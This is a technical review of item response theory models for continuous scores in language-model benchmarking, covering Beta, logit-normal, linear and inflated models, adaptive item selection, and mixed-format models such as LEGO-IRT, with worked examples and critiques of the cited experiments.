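On this scale, the curve of expected score against ability does not have to be S-shaped. The table shows expected scores on an item of difficulty 0.5.

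| Discrimination | Ability 0.01 | Ability 0.1 | Ability 0.5 | Ability 0.9 | Ability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

With a discrimination of 2, the item mainly distinguishes among respondents of middling ability. With a discrimination of 0.5, the curve is flat in the middle and steep at both ends, so the item distinguishes among the weakest respondents and among the strongest. With a negative discrimination, the curve falls, meaning that better respondents score lower, which can reveal a faulty item.

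Chen and colleagues tested β³-IRT on students' answers from 33 online courses. They compared it with a version of Noel and Dauvier's model to which they added a discrimination parameter. For each course, they trained both models on 90 per cent of the data and predicted the rest, repeating this 30 times. β³-IRT had the lower prediction error on every course. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its flexible curves, since about 46 per cent of the questions had a discrimination between -1 and 1, the range that produces curves without an S shape.

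Flexible curves can't explain the result, because the two models can make exactly the same predictions. The expected score in β³-IRT is

$$E[X] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta'-b')}}, \qquad \theta' = \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}, \quad b' = \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

This is the ordinary logistic curve with ability and difficulty on a different scale. Chen and colleagues trained both models on the expected score alone, but they started β³-IRT from values based on each student's and each question's record of right and wrong answers, and the other model from random values. On most courses the other model did worse than predicting 0.5 for every answer, which suggests a failure in training. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of the continuous scale, because even within one model, the continuous and pass/fail data had different targets to predict.

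Fitting β³-IRT can also give discriminations the wrong sign. A high score is consistent with ability above the item's difficulty and a positive discrimination, but also with ability below the difficulty and a negative discrimination. In *β⁴-IRT*, Ferreira-Junior, Silva Filho and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 respondents and 1,000 items, and β³-IRT got 109 of the 1,000 signs wrong. Holding every discrimination at 1 for the first 1,000 training steps reduced this to 37.

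β⁴-IRT splits the discrimination into a sign and a size. With the early steps held fixed in the same way, the split alone still left 77 wrong signs. Ferreira-Junior and colleagues then started each ability at the respondent's average score and each difficulty at 1 minus the item's average score. They set each sign from the correlation between the item's scores and these starting abilities, and kept it fixed. No signs came out wrong. Better starting values therefore did most of the work. The test was an easy one, however, since each simulated score was the average of 100 draws and contained little noise.

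### Linear factor models

The simplest model for continuous scores replaces the logistic curve with a straight line. Mellenbergh set it out as a latent-trait model in 1994, and Ferrando (2009) worked out measures of difficulty, discrimination and information for it. If difficulty is the ability at which the expected score is 0.5, the model is

$$X = 0.5 + s(\theta-b)+\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

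where $s$ is the slope of the line. Psychologists know this as factor analysis with a single factor. Each score contributes information $s^2/\sigma^2$ at every ability, the ability estimate has a simple formula, and scores of exactly 0 and 1 cause no difficulty in the calculation.

But a straight line eventually leaves the range of possible scores. With a slope of 0.25, a respondent 2.5 above an item's difficulty has an expected score of 1.125. The model also assumes the same spread everywhere, although scores with an average near 0 or 1 have little room to vary. Such scores are often skewed too, which makes a normal distribution a poor choice (Kloft, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023, *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*). Some adaptive tests keep the normal distribution but let its variance shrink towards both ends of the scale. A linear model with constant variance is most defensible when nearly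 all scores lie well inside the range, as when ROUGE scores run from 0.3 to 0.5.

### The same scores in three models

Suppose a respondent scores 0.6 on an item of difficulty 0 and 0.7 on an item of difficulty 0.5, both with discrimination 1. The logit-normal model has $\sigma = 0.7$, the Beta model has a precision of 10, and the linear model has a slope of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. These values give the three models similar curves and spreads in the middle of the scale.

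In the logit-normal model, the log-odds of the two scores are 0.41 and 0.85. Adding each item's difficulty gives ability estimates of 0.41 from the first item and 1.35 from the second. The combined estimate is their average, 0.88, with a standard error of $0.7/\sqrt{2} = 0.49$.

The Beta model has no such shortcut. A computer searches for the ability that satisfies

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mu_i(1-\mu_i)\left[\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}-\psi(\mu_i\nu)+\psi((1-\mu_i)\nu)\right] = 0$$

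where $\psi$ is the digamma function, another standard function. The bracket is the gap between the observed log-odds and their expected value, and the factor $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$ gives less weight to items whose expected score is near 0 or 1. The solution is 0.84, with a standard error of 0.44. At that ability, the expected scores are 0.70 and 0.58, so the respondent did worse than expected on the first item and better on the second. The linear model gives 0.85, with a standard error of 0.42.

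The models disagree much more when a score is close to 1. Here the first score stays at 0.6 and the second changes:

| Second score | Linear | Logit-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.75 | 2.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.45 | 3.91 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1.45 | No estimate | No estimate |

The linear model's estimate hardly changes when a score rises from 0.99 to 0.999, while the logit-normal estimate rises by more than one unit of ability. The Beta estimate rises less, because the second item loses weight as its expected score approaches 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the respondent would pass both items in every row, and the pass/fail model would have no finite estimate for any row.

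### Exact zeros and ones

Scores of exactly 0 and 1 are common in language model evaluation. For example, a summary can share no word sequence with the reference text, an answer can earn every rubric point, and a model can solve a problem in all ten attempts. The log-odds of such scores are infinite, and the density of a Beta distribution at 0 or 1 is usually zero or infinite.

Analysts often shrink the scores inward first. Li and Shin divide the range into equal cells, one for each possible score, and replace each score with the midpoint of its cell. Whole percentages have 101 possible values, so a perfect score becomes 0.995. A pass rate over ten attempts has only 11, so a perfect score becomes 0.955. Moving the second score further makes some sense, because ten successes are weaker evidence than a hundred. But small changes near 1 can change the ability estimate a lot, as the last table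 shows.

A few such scores are enough to do harm. Molenaar, Cúri and Bazán (2022), in *Zero and One Inflated Item Response Theory Models for Bounded Continuous Data*, found in real and simulated data that shrinking scores inward can greatly affect parameter estimates, even when only 5 per cent of the scores lie on one of the limits. Their remedy models exact zeros and ones separately, using a graded response model with three categories:

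$$P(X=0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{a\theta-\gamma_0}}, \qquad P(X=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\theta-\gamma_1)}}$$

The remaining probability goes to scores strictly between 0 and 1, which follow a Beta, logit-normal or other continuous distribution. If $a=1$, $\gamma_0=-2$ and $\gamma_1=1$, a respondent of ability 1 scores exactly 0 with probability 0.05, exactly 1 with probability 0.50, and something in between with probability 0.45.

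If the in-between scores average 0.73, the respondent's overall expected score is $0.50+0.45\times0.73 = 0.83$. The overall expected score therefore no longer follows the plain logistic curve, and difficulty is no longer simply the ability at which the expected score is 0.5. Each item also needs five parameters, and the same discrimination has to describe both how often a respondent gets a perfect score and how good its imperfect answers are. Li and Shin object that an ordinary Beta distribution with low precision can also pile up scores near 0 and 1, so it is hard to tell whether a dataset needs the extra parameters.

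In the logit-normal model, the difficulty $b_c$ goes to infinity as the cutoff approaches 1, so no respondent can score exactly 1. Samejima (1983) had already proposed another approach in *A General Model for the Homogeneous Case of the Continuous Response*, which lets the difficulty stay finite at both ends of the score range. In one of the paper's examples, it rises in a straight line from -2 at a score of 0 to 2 at a score of 1. With a normal curve and a discrimination of 1, a respondent of ability 1 then gets a perfect score 16 per cent of the time. This example amounts to a linear factor model in which values above 1 count as 1 and values below 0 count as 0. *A continuous item response model using a censored normal distribution* develops the same idea as a faster and more easily interpreted alternative to the inflated models.

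Zopluoglu and Lockwood (2024) ran the largest test of the inflated models in *A Comparative Study of Item Response Theory Models for Mixed Discrete-Continuous Responses*, using 1.79 million answers by language learners to 2,738 dictation items from the Duolingo English Test. Each score measured how closely the typed sentence matched the spoken one, and 47 per cent of the scores were exactly 1. Zopluoglu and Lockwood fitted inflated versions of three models to five sixths of the answers and predicted the rest. Compared with predicting the average score every time, the Beta model reduced the squared error by 14.4 per cent, the logit-normal model by 11.4 per cent, and a model based on the simplex distribution by 6.8 per cent.

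The three models' ability estimates nevertheless correlated at 0.98 or higher when the models also used the test takers' writing and speaking scores. The choice between these distributions therefore matters more for predicting individual scores than for ranking respondents. All three models underestimated how often test takers do unusually badly, perhaps because of a moment's distraction. Zopluoglu and Lockwood did not fit a pass/fail model, so their results don't show how much information a cutoff would have lost.

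### Calibration with Beta and pass/fail models

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct comparisons. They want to predict how a language model's performance grows with training compute, or with the number of attempts at each problem. Their Beta-IRT uses the probability that the language model gives to the text of the right answer, or the share of its attempts that succeed, rather than right/wrong marks. It keeps the logistic curve as the mean, with or without a discrimination parameter for each item, and adds a precision parameter.

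Truong and colleagues first tested calibration in a simulation with 100 items and 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 respondents. They drew the abilities and difficulties from standard normal distributions and calculated each respondent's true probability of passing each item. They fitted the pass/fail model to a single pass or fail for each respondent and item, drawn using that probability. They fitted the Beta model to the probability itself, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They ran each setting ten times and compared the estimated item parameters with the true ones.

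| Model | Beta calibration | Pass/fail calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | Typical error below 0.05 and correlation above 0.999 with 2 respondents | Comparable accuracy, by their account, with 64 or more |
| Difficulty and discrimination | Typical error below 0.7 at every number of respondents | Approaches the Beta model's error only with 128 |

They summarise the result as needing 30 to 60 times fewer respondents. For the difficulty-only model, "comparable" must be meant loosely. Even if all the abilities were known, 64 marks from respondents with an even chance of passing would leave a standard error of 0.25 on an item's difficulty. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 1,600 respondents.

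The advantage is so large because the simulated probabilities have very little noise. When the true pass probability is 0.5, a pass rate needs 2,500 attempts to reach a standard error of 0.01. Two respondents with pass rates this precise would give 5,000 answers per item, compared with 64 from 64 respondents marked once. Using pass rates therefore reduces the number of different language models needed for calibration, but can greatly increase the number of answers. That may still be worthwhile, because sampling more answers is easier than finding more language models. Probabilities read directly from a model avoid the extra sampling.

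The simulation also assumes that every true probability lies exactly on the logistic curve. Real language models have different gaps in knowledge, so two models of equal ability may have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of answering the same question correctly. On an item with an expected score of 0.5, a continuous score carries 2,500 times as much information as a pass/fail mark if scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, but only about six times as much if the standard deviation is 0.2. The saving on real benchmarks could therefore be much smaller than 30 to 60 times.

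For a test on real models, Truong and colleagues used the results of 6,612 checkpoints from DataDecide, the collection of small models trained on 25 datasets, on 37,682 multiple-choice items from ten benchmarks. They calibrated the items on the models trained on five randomly chosen datasets, about a fifth of the collection or roughly 1,300 checkpoints, so this experiment did not test calibration with only a few respondents.

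For the other 20 datasets, they estimated each checkpoint's ability from 50 items per benchmark, fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of training compute, and extended it to models with 1 billion parameters. They scored each method by its decision accuracy, using the large models' actual accuracies as the target, and averaged over five random splits. They compared Beta and pass/fail latent-trait models, each with and without discrimination, against conventional scaling curves fitted to accuracy or to the probability of the right answer.

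On ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, the Beta models tied with the conventional curve fitted to probabilities, and both did better than the methods that used accuracy. The benefit seems to come from the probabilities, since the latent-trait model added nothing to decision accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, the Beta models did best, so the latent-trait model helped as well. Truong and colleagues found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they attribute to items that are too similar. On BoolQ, item difficulties had a standard deviation of only 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

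The scores used in the Beta and pass/fail models differ in what they measure as well as in scale. Truong and colleagues calculate the probability from the text of the right answer alone, adjusted for its length, while accuracy also depends on the wrong options. Part of the Beta models' advantage may therefore come from measuring a different quantity. None of the six methods isolated the effect of binarisation by applying a pass/fail cutoff to the same probability.

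The smaller experiment on repeated attempts used pass rates, for which this problem doesn't arise. Truong and colleagues collected 2,500 attempts by 12 language models at each of 120 questions from four benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025. They dropped questions that almost no attempt solved. In each of 100 random splits of the models, they calibrated the questions on eight models and allowed the other four 50 attempts per question. They aimed to predict the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, for larger values of $k$.

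Raw pass rates are poor predictors of success over repeated attempts on hard questions. If a model solves a question in 1 per cent of attempts, it has a 61 per cent chance of failing all of its first 50. Its observed pass rate would then be 0, which implies that it will never succeed, but its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 per cent. Beta-IRT estimates the pass rate from the question's difficulty and the model's results on other questions, so its estimate is never exactly 0. It had a lower average error than raw pass rates for nearly all pairs of model and benchmark. Both methods used the same continuous scores in this comparison, so the improvement came from sharing information between questions and between models.

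## Adaptive testing with continuous scores

In an adaptive test, each item depends on the respondent's scores so far. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* describes the usual loop, in which the evaluator gives the item with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate, records the score, updates the estimate, and repeats until the test reaches a set length or precision. Suppose the current estimate is 0.8 and three Rasch items remain, with difficulties -1, 0.5 and 2. Their information is 0.12, 0.24 and 0.18, so the respondent gets the item of difficulty 0.5. In the Rasch model, the most informative item is always the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.

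Hofmann and colleagues used pass/fail scores and separated the effect of choosing items from that of the latent-trait model. Scoring by ability instead of accuracy made one benchmark a better predictor of ranks on another, while adaptive selection made scores steadier during training. Compared with tinyBenchmarks at 100 items per benchmark, the full method reduced the average error in predicted rank only from 9.8 places to 8.7, but it reduced total variation (the sum of the ups and downs in a training curve relative to its net change) from 30.5 to 6.1.

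### A normal model whose variance depends on the mean

Balkır and colleagues extended adaptive testing to continuous scores in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. They assume that a score follows a normal distribution with a logistic mean and a variance that shrinks towards both ends of the scale:

$$X \sim N\big(\mu,\ k\,\mu(1-\mu)\big), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Each item has its own difficulty $b$, but all items scored with the same metric on the same benchmark share one noise parameter $k$. The variance has the same form as in the Beta model with fixed precision, where $k = 1/(\nu+1)$.

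When the mean and variance $\sigma^2$ of a normal score both depend on ability, the score's Fisher information has two parts:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{(\mu')^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\big[(\sigma^2)'\big]^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The primes mark rates of change with ability. For the logistic curve, $\mu' = \mu(1-\mu)$, and the variance changes at the rate $k(1-2\mu)\mu(1-\mu)$. Substituting these gives

$$I(\theta) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}+\frac{(1-2\mu)^2}{2}$$

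The first term comes from the change in the expected score. The second arises because the spread of the scores also depends on ability. Balkır and colleagues use only the first term. With $k = 0.1$, the two terms compare as follows:

| Expected score | Information from the mean | Omitted variance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.08 | 2.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
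| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Whether the omission changes the choice of items depends on $k$. The total information also equals

$$I(\theta) = \left(\frac{1}{k}-2\right)\mu(1-\mu)+\frac{1}{2}$$

If $k$ is below 1/2, both this total and the simplified version rise with $\mu(1-\mu)$, so they rank the items identically. The best item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the language model's ability, as in the Rasch model. If $k$ is above 1/2, the full formula gives slightly higher values for items with $\mu$ near 0 or 1. At $k = 0.54$, information ranges only from 0.46 to 0.50. The identical ranking also depends on all items having the same $k$, and if some were noisier than others, the two formulas could rank them differently.

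Balkır and colleagues reran their experiments with the full formula. On the eight combinations of benchmark and metric where $k$ was below 1/2, the test chose the same items in every run. On the ninth, where $k$ was close to 1/2, the full formula chose more items at the extremes, and Kendall's tau between the test's ranking and the ranking on all items fell from 0.67 to 0.38.

The variance term is also the least believable part of the model. When $k = 0.1$ and an item's expected score is 0.001, the normal distribution puts 46 per cent of scores below 0, even though scores cannot be negative, yet the variance term contributes almost 0.5 to the item's information.

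Omitting the variance term also simplifies the ability estimate. Without a prior, the estimate is the ability at which the expected scores add up to the observed scores:

$$\sum_i x_i = \sum_i \mu_i$$

This is the Rasch rule with the total score in place of the number of passes. A respondent that scores 0.6 on an item of difficulty 0 and 0.7 on one of difficulty 0.5 gets an ability of 0.88, close to the estimates from the Beta, logit-normal and linear models. If the second score is exactly 1, the estimate is 1.66, whereas the Beta and logit-normal models give none. The noise parameter $k$ affects the standard errors of these estimates but not the estimates themselves. For the first pair of scores, the standard error is 0.47 with $k = 0.1$ and 1.49 with $k = 1$.

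### What the noise parameter measures

The parameter $k$ is the ratio of a score's variance to that of a coin flip with the same mean. When $k = 0.1$, the score carries about ten times as much information through its mean as the coin flip does, but only about 1.6 times as much as a pass/fail mark made by setting a cutoff at the mean.

A score between 0 and 1 can't have a higher variance than a coin flip with the same mean, so an estimate of $k$ above 1 means the curve for the expected score fits badly. Suppose the curve predicts 0.1 on an item where respondents average 0.6. The squared error is at least 0.25 on average, while $\mu(1-\mu)$ is only 0.09, so the estimate of $k$ from this item alone would be at least about 2.8. Smaller errors can also inflate the estimate without pushing it above 1, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the metric is noisy.

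Balkır and colleagues define discrimination as $a = 1/\sqrt{k}$, so the simplified information becomes $a^2\mu(1-\mu)$, the same formula as in the two-parameter pass/fail model. Although the formulas match, lowering $k$ reduces the noise around a fixed curve, whereas raising discrimination in a pass/fail model makes the curve steeper. The table compares $k = 0.1$ with the matching discrimination of 3.16.

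| Ability minus difficulty | Expected continuous score | Information | Probability of a pass | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.97 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

Choosing the right item therefore matters much less in the continuous model. An item with an expected score of 0.2 or 0.8 gives 64 per cent as much information as the best possible item. In the pass/fail model with a discrimination of 3.16, an item at the same distance from the respondent's ability gives only 5 per cent as much. If all of a benchmark's items had expected scores between 0.2 and 0.8, perfect selection could reduce the number of items needed by at most 36 per cent compared with random choice.

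Selection helps even less when items are alike, because an adaptive test then has little to choose between. This is the case on BoolQ and HellaSwag, where Truong and colleagues found low, flat information curves. A test whose items have similar difficulties can still be informative, since a hundred identical items that match a respondent's ability would measure it well.

### Ranking several models at once

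The method that Balkır and colleagues tested ranks a group of models together. It calculates the probability that each pair of neighbours in the current ranking is in the right order, and stops testing pairs that reach 95 per cent. It gives further items to models in unresolved pairs, favouring cheaper models. Any pair still below 95 per cent when the budget runs out counts as a tie.

With 20 well-matched items per model and $k = 0.1$, each ability has a standard error of 0.14. Two models' abilities must then differ by about 0.33 to reach 95 per cent, which is a gap of 8 points out of 100 on an item of medium difficulty. With $k = 0.54$, the gap must be 19 points.

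The experiments used 21 models from six families, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, each at four temperatures. The five benchmarks covered summarizing biomedical articles and government reports, translating Turkish to English, answering questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and detecting personal information in documents. Some benchmarks had several metrics, so there were nine pairs of benchmark and metric. For each pair, Balkır and colleagues calibrated the items on 17 models and ranked the other four. They did this for five different groups of four, with 20 random seeds per group.

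The study compared three ways of choosing items. For each, it measured how well the resulting ranking agreed with the ranking on the whole benchmark. The adaptive method used about 2 per cent of the items.

| Items | Average Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs per 100 groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.75 | 75 |
| Fixed subset | 0.71 | 87 |
| Random, at the same cost | 0.62 | 114 |

The fixed subset beat the adaptive method on four of the nine combinations. The 20 seeds reuse the same five groups of models, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than runs. A difference of 0.04 with four losses out of nine is weak evidence that adapting the items to each model helps. A fixed subset also has the advantage that errors in estimated item difficulty affect every model and largely cancel out in the ranking, which they don't when models take different items.

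The adaptive method's advantage over random selection was largest with small budgets and shrank as the budget grew. At 20 items per model, random selection matched or slightly beat the adaptive method on government reports and personal information.

How well random items compare with adaptively chosen ones also depends on how evaluators use the scores. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests latent-trait methods against regressions that predict a model's full benchmark score from its scores on a few items. One of the stronger baselines draws 10,000 random subsets of items, fits a regression for each on 75 per cent of the models, and tests it on the rest. Like adaptive testing, and unlike a plain average of scores on random items, this baseline uses data from models already evaluated on the benchmark.

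The adaptive method correctly ordered 99 per cent of the pairs it did not call ties. In the first version of the paper, this accuracy was 95 per cent, and the method called 52 per cent of pairs ties, although only 26 per cent were tied on the full benchmark. We should also expect a 95 per cent threshold to give an accuracy above 95 per cent, because many pairs exceed the threshold by a wide margin.

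The threshold applies to each pair separately. Four ranked models form three neighbouring pairs, so if each pair independently had a 5 per cent chance of being in the wrong order, the chance of at least one error would be 14 per cent.

Balkır and colleagues tested the method on new model families by calibrating it on 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranking one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon's Nova family. In the first version of the paper, average tau was 0.84 with adaptively chosen items and 0.68 with random ones. This suggests that item difficulties carry over to new families, but the test used only one group of three models, and with three models a single reversed pair lowers tau by 0.67.

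### How well the variance formula fits

Balkır and colleagues checked the variance formula by grouping items with similar expected scores and comparing the predicted and observed variance in each group. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean a perfect prediction, and a negative value means the formula did worse than assuming the same variance in every group.

| Benchmark and metric | $k$ | $R^2$ of the variance formula | Adaptive tau |
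|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.06 | -8.2 | 0.96 |
| Biomedical summaries, BERTScore | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Biomedical summaries, readability | 0.18 | -666 | 0.78 |
| Government reports, ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Turkish to English, BLEU | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Turkish to English, COMET | 0.06 | -20.3 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA, judge rating | 0.15 | -1.2 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA, BERTScore | 0.14 | -1524 | 0.52 |
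| Personal information, F1-based score | 0.54 | -20.5 | 0.67 |

The variance formula fitted moderately well on three combinations and badly on six, but one of the bad fits produced the best ranking. The way ability is estimated probably explains this. Apart from the influence of a prior, the estimate depends on the expected scores and not on the variance, so a wrong variance formula need not distort the ranking.

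The standard errors depend on the variance. Balkır and colleagues argue that omitting the variance term overstates the standard errors, which makes their method cautious. That holds only if the variance formula is right. If scores vary twice as much as the formula predicts, the standard errors from the mean term are too small by a factor of 1.4, and the method may stop too early.

A low $k$ doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. On TruthfulQA with BERTScore, $k$ was only 0.14, but all the models scored within 0.7 per cent of each other, so even small errors could change their order.

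How the scores were prepared may also affect these results. For the biomedical summaries, Balkır and colleagues rescaled the scores on each item so that the lowest from any model at any temperature became 0 and the highest became 1. A score of 0.6 therefore means 60 per cent of the way from the worst output to the best on that item. Because the range covered all 21 models, the held-out models slightly influenced the scores used for calibration.

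### The cost of calibration

Calibration requires 17 models to answer every item at four temperatures, which amounts to 68 full evaluations. For the biomedical summaries, this cost $227. A full evaluation of one new model cost $3.46 and an adaptive one about $0.05, so the savings cover the cost of calibration after about 70 new evaluations. Balkır and colleagues note that developers can reach this number while building a single model, because they evaluate many checkpoints and settings. Using fewer models or temperatures would lower the cost, but they did not test how much this would reduce accuracy.

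The break-even point is much later if the alternative is a larger random sample. If the computation for the 68 full evaluations used in calibration were instead spread over 1,000 new evaluations, each could include another 6.8 per cent of the items. Evaluators could then choose between adaptive tests with 2 per cent of the items and random tests with almost 9 per cent. Calibration is more worthwhile when a public leaderboard already has the item scores.

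New benchmarks have no such records. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) raises this problem and proposes a stopping rule that needs no calibrated items. It also notes that some safety-critical tasks require running every item. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* has lead authors who work for Trismik, which gives them a commercial interest in adaptive testing. Cambridge Enterprise's *Helping AI engineers evaluate generative models up to 180x faster* is about Trismik's adaptive evaluation platform.

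### The missing comparison with pass/fail scores

Balkır and colleagues did not run their method on binarised scores. Its gain over choosing items at random combines the effects of item selection, the adjustment for difficulty and the allocation of items between models, so it doesn't measure what is lost by binarising. A direct test would apply a cutoff to the scores for the same outputs, recalibrate the items, and run the same adaptive method on the pass/fail marks.

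The loss from pass/fail scoring in an adaptive test could be fairly small, because adaptive selection favours items with expected scores near 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 is close to the mean. If the latent-trait model is correct and $k$ is 0.1, about 31 pass/fail items would give as much information as 20 continuous ones. With randomly chosen items, the cutoff would often be further from the mean. On an item with an expected score of 0.73, a cutoff of 0.5 would keep only 22 per cent of the information from the mean.

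## Models that take pass/fail and continuous scores together

Suppose a language model solves 60 of 100 mathematics problems and averages 0.41 on ROUGE over 100 summaries. The average of the two results, about 0.51, means little, because 0.41 may be an excellent ROUGE score while 60 per cent may be a poor result on easy problems. A cutoff would turn the ROUGE scores into passes and fails, so one pass/fail model could cover both benchmarks, but it would discard information. Some latent-trait models avoid this by estimating one ability from both kinds of score.

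In the example above, each item has one format, and the format differs between the two benchmarks. The same item can also have different formats for different respondents. On a multiple-choice question, for example, some language models expose the probability of the correct option, while others only return an answer that evaluators mark right or wrong. When each item has one format, its difficulty can account for ROUGE scores running low. Mixing formats within an item is more demanding because a single difficulty has to fit both.

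### A separate distribution for each item

Statisticians developed models for mixed response formats well before today's language models. Moustaki's *A latent trait and a latent class model for mixed observed variables* (1996) covered right/wrong and continuous items. *Generalized Latent Trait Models* (Moustaki and Knott, 2000) extended the method to counts, unordered categories and positive measurements such as durations. Moustaki and Knott applied it to survey data, where one questionnaire often contains several types of answer.

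Each item has its own response distribution, and all the distributions depend on the same ability. If scores on different items are independent given ability, the probability of a respondent's whole set of scores is a product, averaged over the possible abilities:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int \Big[\prod_{i} g_i(x_i\mid\theta)\Big]\,h(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $g_i$ is the response distribution of item $i$, and $h$ is the distribution of ability among respondents, usually a standard normal. For a pass/fail item, $g_i$ is the pass probability or the fail probability. For a continuous item, it is the height of a normal curve at the observed score. The $g_i$ can have different forms for different items.

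The distributions also determine how much each item counts. A normal model divides the gap between observed and expected score by the item's noise variance, so a precise item affects the ability estimate more than a noisy one. A pass/fail item has no separate noise parameter.

### How LEGO-IRT works

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, brought this design to language models under the name LEGO-IRT. For a continuous item $j$, they convert the score to log-odds and assume a normal distribution, which is the logit-normal model of continuous scores. For a pass/fail item, they use the two-parameter logistic model:

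$$\log\frac{X_j}{1-X_j} \sim N\big(a_j(\theta-b_j),\,\sigma_j^2\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(X_j=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

Every continuous item has its own noise $\sigma_j$. (Liao and colleagues write the straight line as $a_j\theta-b_j$, so their $b_j$ is discrimination times difficulty.)

A language model may be better at summarising than at mathematics, so LEGO-IRT splits ability into a general part $\psi$ and an offset $\delta_m$ for each benchmark $m$:

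$$\theta_m = \psi+\delta_m$$

If a respondent has a general ability of 0.5 and offsets of 0.3 for summaries and -0.3 for mathematics, its ability is 0.8 on summaries and 0.2 on mathematics. On items with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, its median summary score is 0.69 and its chance of solving a mathematics problem is 55 per cent. For outputs that several metrics have scored, a parallel version of the model has an offset for each metric instead.

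The scores alone can't separate a respondent's general ability from its offsets, because adding 0.1 to the general ability and subtracting 0.1 from each offset changes no prediction. Liao and colleagues separate them with priors that pull the offsets towards zero, and as part of those priors they estimate how the offsets correlate across benchmarks. They fit the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of parameter values in proportion to how well each agrees with the data and the priors. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each ability is.

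Liao and colleagues don't say how to handle continuous scores of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds. BLEU, for example, can return exactly 0. Right/wrong items avoid this problem because they use the pass/fail formula.

### Does LEGO-IRT extend the Rasch model?

Liao and colleagues call their continuous model a natural extension of the Rasch and two-parameter models. They argue that as the noise $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the score approaches the two-parameter model's pass probability, which equals the Rasch model's when $a=1$.

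The Rasch model and the noiseless continuous model share the same curve but produce different scores. In the Rasch model, a respondent of ability 1 passes an item of difficulty 0 73 per cent of the time. In the noiseless continuous model, it scores 0.73 on that item every time. A single continuous score would be enough to determine the respondent's ability exactly, whereas a single pass/fail result in the Rasch model provides Fisher information of only 0.20.

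The model becomes a pass/fail model at the opposite extreme, when the noise $\sigma$ grows without limit and discrimination grows in proportion, so that $a = \sigma a'$ for a fixed $a'$. The log-odds of the score are then $\sigma\,[a'(\theta-b)+\varepsilon]$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal. As $\sigma$ grows, the score approaches 1 if the bracket is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the respondent passes with probability $\Phi(a'(\theta-b))$. This is a two-parameter model with a cumulative normal curve instead of a logistic one. The two curves almost coincide after rescaling by about 1.7, which is why some latent-trait models include the constant 1.702.

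LEGO-IRT has a separate formula for pass/fail items, so it doesn't depend on the claimed limit. But ability means something slightly different in the two formulas, because the logit-normal curve gives the median score rather than the mean. With $\sigma = 2$, the respondent above would average about 0.65 on a continuous item, not 0.73.

### What the LEGO-IRT experiments tested

Liao and colleagues ran 70 language models on 8,918 items from five benchmarks. MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the Chinese-language C-Eval are multiple-choice tests marked right or wrong. The other two are XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, and a translation task from the WMT20 competition. The researchers scored the summaries and translations with seven metrics, including BLEU, two forms of ROUGE and three of BERTScore.

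On the continuous benchmarks, LEGO-IRT predicted a held-out tenth of the scores from the rest with lower error than three baselines: the overall average, the language model's average and the item's average. None of these baselines uses both which language model answered and which item it answered, so even a simple sum of a model effect and an item effect might have removed much of LEGO-IRT's advantage.

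At a fixed false-discovery rate, LEGO-IRT also distinguished up to 13 percentage points more pairs of language models than a two-sample t test on the log-odds of the scores. This was again a weak alternative, because the t test treats differences in difficulty between items as noise, even when both language models answered the same items. A paired test would have removed those differences without a latent-trait model.

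The 3 per cent figure comes from a test in which Liao and colleagues calibrated the items on 65 language models, then scored five new models on a growing number of items. The prediction error levelled off after about 50 items. That is a small share of a benchmark, but the calibration had already used the 65 models' scores on every item, or about 133,000 scores for the 2,050 XSum items.

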